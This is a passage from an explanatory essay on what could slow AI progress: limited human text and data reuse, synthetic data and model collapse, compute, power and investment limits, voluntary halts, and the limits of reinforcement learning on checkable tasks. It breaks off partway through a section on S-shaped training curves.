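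Most languages reached this point long ago. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a filtered web collection may contain only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Even Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Chinese developers can also train on English, so a shortage of Chinese text doesn't have to stall their models, though it may leave them weaker on local topics written about mostly in Chinese.

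### Using the same text again

The cheapest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some of which made as many as 1,500 passes through the same data. One of their largest models made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model which had read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes helped less, and the returns faded very quickly after about 16. They summarised the results in a formula:

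D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D' is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* is about 15. Four passes over the original text are then as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and an unlimited number is equivalent to 16 times as much.

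In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional pass does more damage than the last, and that the damage is greater in larger models. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the model's weights towards zero during training, reduced the damage by about 70%.

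Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. The usual training method reached a loss of 3.75 at best, because both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually caused overfitting. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

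The factor of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but five models of 1.4 billion parameters already achieved a factor of 3.75. Running five models for every answer would take five times as much computing as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had eight models write text and trained a single small model on it together with the original data. The small model kept 83% of the benefit.

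More careful training also makes more passes over the same data useful. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) used smaller batches, so the model processed less text before each update of its weights. This makes the updates noisier, which seems to make memorising harder. Together with a few other changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, smaller batches raised the best number of passes from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a model a tenth of that size could use 240.

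These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because several of them fix the same problem. For example, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, do better when data are scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the standard one. When they gave both kinds of model strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from the standard model's poor protection against overfitting. Hiding some of the words still helped standard models a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

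It is unclear whether any of this works at the size of a leading model. Kim and colleagues predict that their advantage will persist with more data, but they tested it on at most 1.6 billion tokens. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, they found that repeating text stops helping sooner when the model is larger or there is more text per parameter. If their formula holds for a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, even unlimited repetition is worth only about 1.6 times the original text. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 16 times.

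Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. They also used batches of 512 sequences throughout. Min found that a batch size of 512 cut the best number of passes from 20 to 8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before the other improvements. Some of the decline that Qin and colleagues measured may therefore come from their training method. A direct test would be expensive because it would need a large model, a well-tuned method and many passes.

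Even if repetition works at that size, it may take too long. Training with small batches requires many updates one after another, and adding more chips doesn't speed that up much. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years to get nearly all the benefit of repetition. Developers would settle for larger batches and a somewhat higher loss.

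### Text written by models

Models can produce text far faster than people do. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models that learn from other models' text may get worse, a process known as model collapse.

Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions some rare fact, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes a thousand sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact or pass it on to its successor. Later generations lose other rare facts and can't recover them. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as if they were true.

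Shumailov and colleagues showed in a *Nature* paper that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data lost track of the original data within a few generations and began to write nonsense, according to the article *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제. Rare cases vanished because the models treated them as errors.

Model collapse depends on each generation's text replacing the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers can keep the human text and add the new text to it. In the example above, the rare fact then stays in the training data even if later models leave it out. Developers have no reason to delete their human-written data, so a leading company is unlikely to run into the pure form of model collapse by accident. A milder form could still affect them, because new web pages increasingly contain AI-written text that is hard to filter out.

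Kim and colleagues criticise Gerstgrasser and colleagues for comparing models that had different amounts of compute and data, but their own experiment supports the same conclusion. They used a 300-million-parameter model to generate text, mixed that text with the real data, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was much better than the first.

This result is surprising because the teacher's text contains no information beyond what was in the original data and the teacher's random starting point. One explanation is that separately trained models learn different patterns from the same data, and the student learns its teacher's patterns as well as its own. If so, model-written text helps developers extract more of the information in the human text, and the benefit must end once they have extracted all of it.

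Rewriting existing text has a similar limit. Qin and colleagues describe earlier studies in which rephrased web pages made training about three times as fast, and a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it 5 to 10 times as fast. Faster training saves compute but doesn't add facts. In their own experiments, paraphrases worked better than plain repetition only for very small models, and they predict that paraphrasing will be ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Their paraphrases came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and those from a stronger model might work better.

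Developers currently train models on a mix of human-written and synthetic (model-written) text. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often gives worse results than a mix that includes some human writing. Synthetic text is most useful where something other than the model can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. The check adds information by separating correct attempts from incorrect ones.

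### Other media and direct experience

Developers can also train on data other than prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images and video would roughly quadruple the searchable web's 510 trillion tokens if every token were as useful as text, but that demand would catch up with supply again in less than two years. Some scientific fields, such as genomics, produce far more data, though it isn't clear that training on DNA sequences would make a model better at anything else.

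Developers can keep producing data from experience. A model acts in a simulated or real environment, for example by running a program or using a website, and the result may contain information that nobody has written down. Genewein and colleagues think such data may let developers get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly.

In software, the supply of experience grows with compute, so unlike the supply of web data, it can keep up with demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's report on 2030 says that reasoning models already turn compute into training data this way, and that the human contribution can grow much more slowly.

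People still have to build the environments and supply examples of good work. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and that start-ups turn real software into training exercises. These methods draw on skills that people already have. When AI becomes better than the best people at a task, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking longer about each one. AI will also have very little to read about any new technique it invents, whereas today's models learned about current techniques from millions of pages written by people.

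Forethought concludes that these problems will slow progress without stopping it. It expects AI to become good enough at AI research to invent a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. Companies could then collect enough data for almost any job within months. Forethought points out that a learning method often works in new areas even when a trained model doesn't, as when AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and Go.

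The AlphaZero example is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go have exact rules and a computer can play as many games as needed, so AlphaZero never had to learn from little data. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data could delay the earlier step, in which AI first becomes as good as human AI researchers. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try next.

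### Where data will stay scarce

Some data are missing only because nobody has recorded them. Forethought calls this a problem of coverage, as distinct from quantity or quality, and gives the example of operating machines in a factory. More web pages wouldn't help. But if the workers and owners agreed, a company could put cameras in factories and collect the data in a few years, so a stall with this cause would be temporary.

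Training data is harder to collect for robotics than for software because a real robot gets only one hour of experience per hour. Companies can run many simulated robots at once, but small errors in the simulation, such as the wrong friction on a wet plate, can make the skills learned there fail in a real kitchen. The best source of data would be millions of robots working in homes, but few people will buy them until they work well. This shortage will probably end too, since every robot that does useful work also adds to the data. However, it could last much longer than the shortage in software.

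In the experimental sciences, the speed of experiments limits how fast new data arrives. Epoch AI expects physical research to advance less than digital research by 2030, and notes that the drugs regulators will approve by then are already in development. If a disease takes ten years to progress, a trial that waits for the outcome takes about ten years, however much compute the researchers have. Researchers can still choose better experiments, run more of them in parallel, or find early signs that predict the outcome. Because data will keep arriving, AI progress in these fields is more likely to slow for a long time than to stop.

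The supply of human-written text is a lasting limit, since no plausible change will make people write twice as much every year. This probably won't stall progress in mathematics and software, because models can learn from their own attempts, which can be checked, instead. It matters more for subjects where the human record is the only evidence, such as ancient history or a language with few surviving texts. Models can learn more from such a record with better methods, and archaeologists may add a little to it, but no amount of compute can recover facts that left no written or other trace.

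## Limits on chips, power, money and permission

Developers can order more chips, unlike human-written text, but nobody can afford the recent pace of buying for long. Growth in training compute will therefore have to slow, perhaps within a few years. AI progress would probably slow too, though how much depends on how far better algorithms can compensate. Progress could slow sooner if investors lose patience, or if voters, governments or developers decide to hold it back.

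### What has kept compute growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The recent trend is uncertain because companies have disclosed little since early 2025. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. Fivefold annual growth from there would give about 2.5 × 10^27 by 2026, but training most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26.

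According to an older Epoch AI breakdown of models since 2018, each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips in a training run as the year before, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. At first they could draw on existing manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to AI chips.

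Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth of training compute. A developer who starts a very long run is stuck with today's methods, while a competitor who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense for this reason, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers bought even more chips to compensate.

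Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. The cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, so compute grows about fivefold a year. If a leading run costs $500 million now, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, it would cost $21 billion in three years, $920 billion in six, and about $140 trillion in ten, which is more than the world produces in a year. If budgets stopped growing, better chips would still increase compute by 49% a year, but a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months.

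The leading companies can postpone this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. But it sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly, since companies could keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

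Growth in the world's total compute may be about to slow. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. With chips improving by 49% a year, purchases of new compute should grow about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The bank UBS forecasts AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). If UBS is right and chips keep improving at the same rate, purchases of new compute will grow 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. Other forecasters are more optimistic about 2027. TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend 60% more than in 2026, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports.

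### The 2024 forecast, two years on

In 2024, a forecast by Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It took four possible constraints and estimated the largest run that each would allow, as Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* sets out:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
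| Power at sites across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would require 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would then rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts. All American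 data centres were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

Latency is the time chips spend waiting for each other between updates to the model's weights. If data centres all over the US trained one model together, signals would need about 0.11 seconds per update to travel between them, which allows at most 240 million updates in 300 days. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a point this helps less and less. Even so, latency would matter only for training runs much larger than the forecast's 2 × 10^29.

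By late 2026, chip supply was well ahead of what the forecast required. Epoch AI had calculated that a developer would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, and that the world would need about 100 million if one company could get only a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

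Power has also grown quickly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. This capacity is spread over many sites, and much of it serves customers.

The largest known single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A developer that used all of it for six months, at 30% of its maximum speed with 8-bit arithmetic, could train a model with about 10^28 operations. That is at least a hundred times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models used. So individual training runs stay at their present size because companies choose to use their chips for other things, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and answering customers, rather than because of a chip shortage.

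Memory is the tightest constraint now. In 2024, Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging as the main bottlenecks in production. Moody's estimates that buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028 (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, 2026). The research firm Gartner sees little chance of real relief from high memory prices before late 2027, and one of its analysts thinks they could last until 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*, 2026). Each dollar buys less compute when memory is expensive, which could cancel some of the improvement in chips. But high prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which would eventually end the shortage.

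Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, Key4biz reports. Several American projects are therefore planning their own power stations. Generating the power is affordable. Epoch AI expects it to cost only about 40% as much as the chips, even in 2030. The delays come mostly from transmission lines, transformers and permits.

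### Longer waits between steps

In 2025, Epoch AI became more pessimistic about how long growth could last. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for them takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it.

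These delays matter because nobody knows how much money the next generation of AI will make. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one. If each round takes longer than the last, growth slows even when every round succeeds. On a simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

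So far, companies have committed money before seeing what each step earns. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, and expects about half of that cost by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The 2025 argument assumed that OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

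Builders can also shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Chip factories are harder to build quickly, and a company that signs contracts for chips years ahead still has to wait for them. The argument may therefore be right about the direction of change but expect it too soon.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay AI. Their model has two equations:

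Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute, and F is whatever function turns the result into a time horizon. In the second equation, which describes how fast algorithms improve, E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms get better.

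When E grows steadily, algorithms in the second equation eventually improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithmic progress then also depends on compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the first equation only if F is a power law. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

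For example, suppose a model can do tasks that take a person 5 hours, and the time horizon doubles every seven months. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes five doublings, or just under three years. If compute grows half as fast, it takes just under six years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones, because more doublings happen at the slower rate.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, this slowdown delays the arrival of a model that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For a model that can complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

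The evidence for the power law is limited. The paper tested it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale the relationship was close to a straight line, and a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. But the line flattened a little for the largest models. Allowing for this lengthened the projected delays. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grew from two years to seven.

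A more important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on how much research people or AI systems do. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, the results hardly changed. Halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute, as they acknowledge. Anthropic's compute spending has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2023, yet its models began to improve nearly twice as fast on a capability index in late 2025. A capability index isn't the same as a time horizon, but Anthropic's progress doesn't look simply proportional to compute.

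Even if the model is right, a slowdown wouldn't necessarily put any milestone permanently out of reach. As long as compute keeps growing, so does the time horizon. In the second equation, algorithms would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, at an ever slower rate but without a ceiling. But people could wait decades for a system they had expected in a few years.

### If the money runs out

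A financial stall would begin with disappointing revenue. Investors would stop lending to AI companies and buying their shares, the companies would cancel orders for chips, and progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms. Epoch AI's report on 2030 lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for growth to fall below its trend.

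The cloud companies have become more dependent on outside money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). They remain profitable because they deduct the cost of equipment from profits gradually. But Moody's warns that if investment keeps exceeding the cash from their operations, borrowing could become expensive enough to slow spending. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

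The *International AI Safety Report* called the returns on this spending uncertain, and a panel of experts convened by Stanford University was more negative. The panel's AI100 report, published every five years, concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way", according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns. It also thought that compute for leading models had become too expensive, and expected further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Gartner has warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could lose much of its value by 2030.

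The best evidence against this is the leading companies' rapid revenue growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic's alone had reached $81 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. But four quarters of 47% growth would still multiply its revenue by almost five.

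OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million on nearly $17 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of some sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, Anthropic's result shows that a leading developer can come close to covering its costs while growing very fast.

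Both the pessimists and the optimists could be right, because AI companies can sell a great deal before their customers profit from it. Customers might eventually lose patience, but none of the 180 technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed in mid-2026 planned to cut their AI budget. There is also no glut of computing power yet. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for model output grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce it about 3.4-fold. Both figures are rough, but AI chip rental prices have also risen in 2026.

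It is less clear whether revenue can justify the spending already planned. If equipment lasts five years, a trillion dollars' worth has to earn about $200 billion a year to recover its purchase price, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and interest. The industry plans to buy at least that much equipment every year. Some of it serves other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, but AI revenue probably has to grow severalfold to pay for the rest. If revenue grows too slowly, weaker companies could fail well before the whole industry cuts back. UBS considers delays and mergers more likely than a general collapse, partly because small, debt-financed cloud companies account for only about 8% of AI capital spending.

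Even a general collapse would leave the existing chips in place, and some that now serve customers might become cheaply available for research. Algorithms could continue to improve, although probably more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments. While investors stayed away, a training run that is ten times too expensive would become affordable in under six years through better chips alone, or in about a year and a half if algorithms also became three times as efficient each year. A collapse would therefore probably cause only a temporary stall, unless it also stopped most of the work on chips and algorithms. Funders have abandoned AI before, in the 1970s and 1980s, and later returned.

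### The least energy an operation can use

Physics sets a permanent limit on how efficient ordinary computers can become. Whenever a computer erases one bit, it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the limit in 1961.

An H100 uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is more than 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because a multiplication in an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip still uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

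Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would need about 50 years to close the 240,000-fold gap to Landauer's limit. Progress will probably stall long before then, because real chips also use energy to move data through wires, and their signals have to be strong enough to stand out from random heat. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has yet built one that could compete with an ordinary AI chip.

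### Halts by choice

People can also decide to stop or slow AI. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. Such votes mostly affect where companies build, since a developer rejected in one county can try another. They could slow the whole industry if most places refused, or if the remaining sites were far from power lines.

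Some proposals for a slowdown come from leading developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to pace frontier development. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, by a standard defined in advance. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move to the next limit.

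OpenAI is proposing this now because it thinks AI might soon contribute as much to pretraining research as it recently has to mathematics. The company thinks a rush of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring research probably wouldn't keep up.

A limit on loss alone would not cover the gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI acknowledges. A developer could keep to the limit and still release better models every few months, at least until reinforcement learning stopped helping. Another problem is that companies currently measure loss on different data. A limit that also covered capability scores would be harder to get around, but developers would have to agree on which tests to use.

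Either kind of limit would be reversible. Developers could lift it when they reached the milestone, and it could collapse if one company broke it or a country refused to take part. Unless the agreement also covered chips, companies would keep buying them during the halt, and researchers would keep finding better methods that they weren't yet allowed to use at full scale. When the limit ended, they could use the new chips and methods together, so AI might make up much of the lost time within months. To slow AI permanently, a halt would have to restrict chips and research too, and last as long as people still knew how to build the models.

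## Training on tasks that can be checked

AI kept improving while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat, largely because developers had begun to use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method works wherever a program can check whether an answer is correct. Progress from it could stall if it only makes models more reliable at things they could already do. Its gains might also fail to spread beyond mathematics, programming and other checkable subjects.

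### How a model learns from a checker

Suppose a developer gives a model a maths problem whose answer is 73. The model writes 16 solutions, and a program compares each final number with 73. Four match and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a right solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the right solutions a little more likely and the wrong ones a little less. After many rounds on thousands of problems, the model might solve this one 14 times out of 16.

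If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. The subtraction leaves 0 for every attempt, so the weights don't change. They also don't change when all 16 are right, so the model learns only from problems that it solves some of the time. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will practically never learn from that problem, however long the developer trains it.

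In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) produced this failure on purpose. Their small model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one arm. With three arms of three points each, it succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned the task with all four training methods they tried. With ten arms of ten points each, it never succeeded before training, and all four methods failed, although three of them were designed to help when successes are rare.

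The model learned the hard task once its training data also included networks with five arms of five points. Other easy networks didn't help. When the easy ones had only two arms, the model learned to try two arms and then give an answer. When the arms were very short, it learned to look up the answer and never learned to search.

Partial credit can also get training started. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, so no model could have seen them before. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle, and ordinary pass/fail training didn't help. They then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. This improved its programs but hardly ever produced a fully correct one. After they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450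 training steps and then rose quickly to nearly 100%. If they had stopped after 400 steps, they would probably have concluded that the method didn't work.

A problem that a model never solves blocks training only until somebody supplies partial credit or suitable easier problems. Researchers can generate both for artificial puzzles, but the block could last much longer in a field where nobody knows what a partly correct answer looks like.

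### The base-model ceiling

Even when training works, it may only bring out abilities that the model already had after pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

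pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare successes common, pass@1 will rise a lot while pass@256 stays about the same.

Yue and colleagues found almost exactly this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition-level maths problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

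| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did much better than the base model with one attempt and slightly worse with 256. On new problems, most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 training steps. Later gains were mostly on problems the model had trained on. In a separate test on a 30-problem competition, the base model solved 23 problems given many attempts. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

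Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

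Later experiments had similar results, at least for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

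### Evidence of new abilities

The main evidence against the ceiling comes from longer training and from tasks that base models are bad at. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model found solution strategies that the base model did not have. Sun and colleagues add that this wider range of strategies appeared on puzzles where the base model had performed poorly.

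*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in the same model. After training on maths problems, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters usually solved fewer maths problems within 1,024 attempts than before. On BoxNet, a puzzle it had rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues think that training changes which strategies a model prefers. Across 240 questions, the base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. Problems that need a strategy favoured by training become easier, but those that need a suppressed one may become practically unsolvable. About 13% of the trained model's solutions followed a strategy that the base model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question, though the base model might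 have used it if given more attempts.

Averages can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so overall pass@256 did not improve.

Sceptics can reply that 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the base model, since no finite number of failures could. But Sun and colleagues' base model failed all of its roughly 12,800 attempts at 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Training raised that rate to nearly 100%, which in practice is a new ability, even if some trace of it was there before.

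The ceiling would not cause an immediate stall even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right. They tested six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 on new problems was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better algorithms could close much of that gap. The ceiling also rises whenever a developer pretrains a better base model, so reinforcement learning would stop producing gains only if pretraining stalled too. Smaller models can also get past the ceiling by learning new strategies from a stronger model's solutions, but this option isn't available to the strongest model.

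### S-shaped curves

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict where a training run would level off. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

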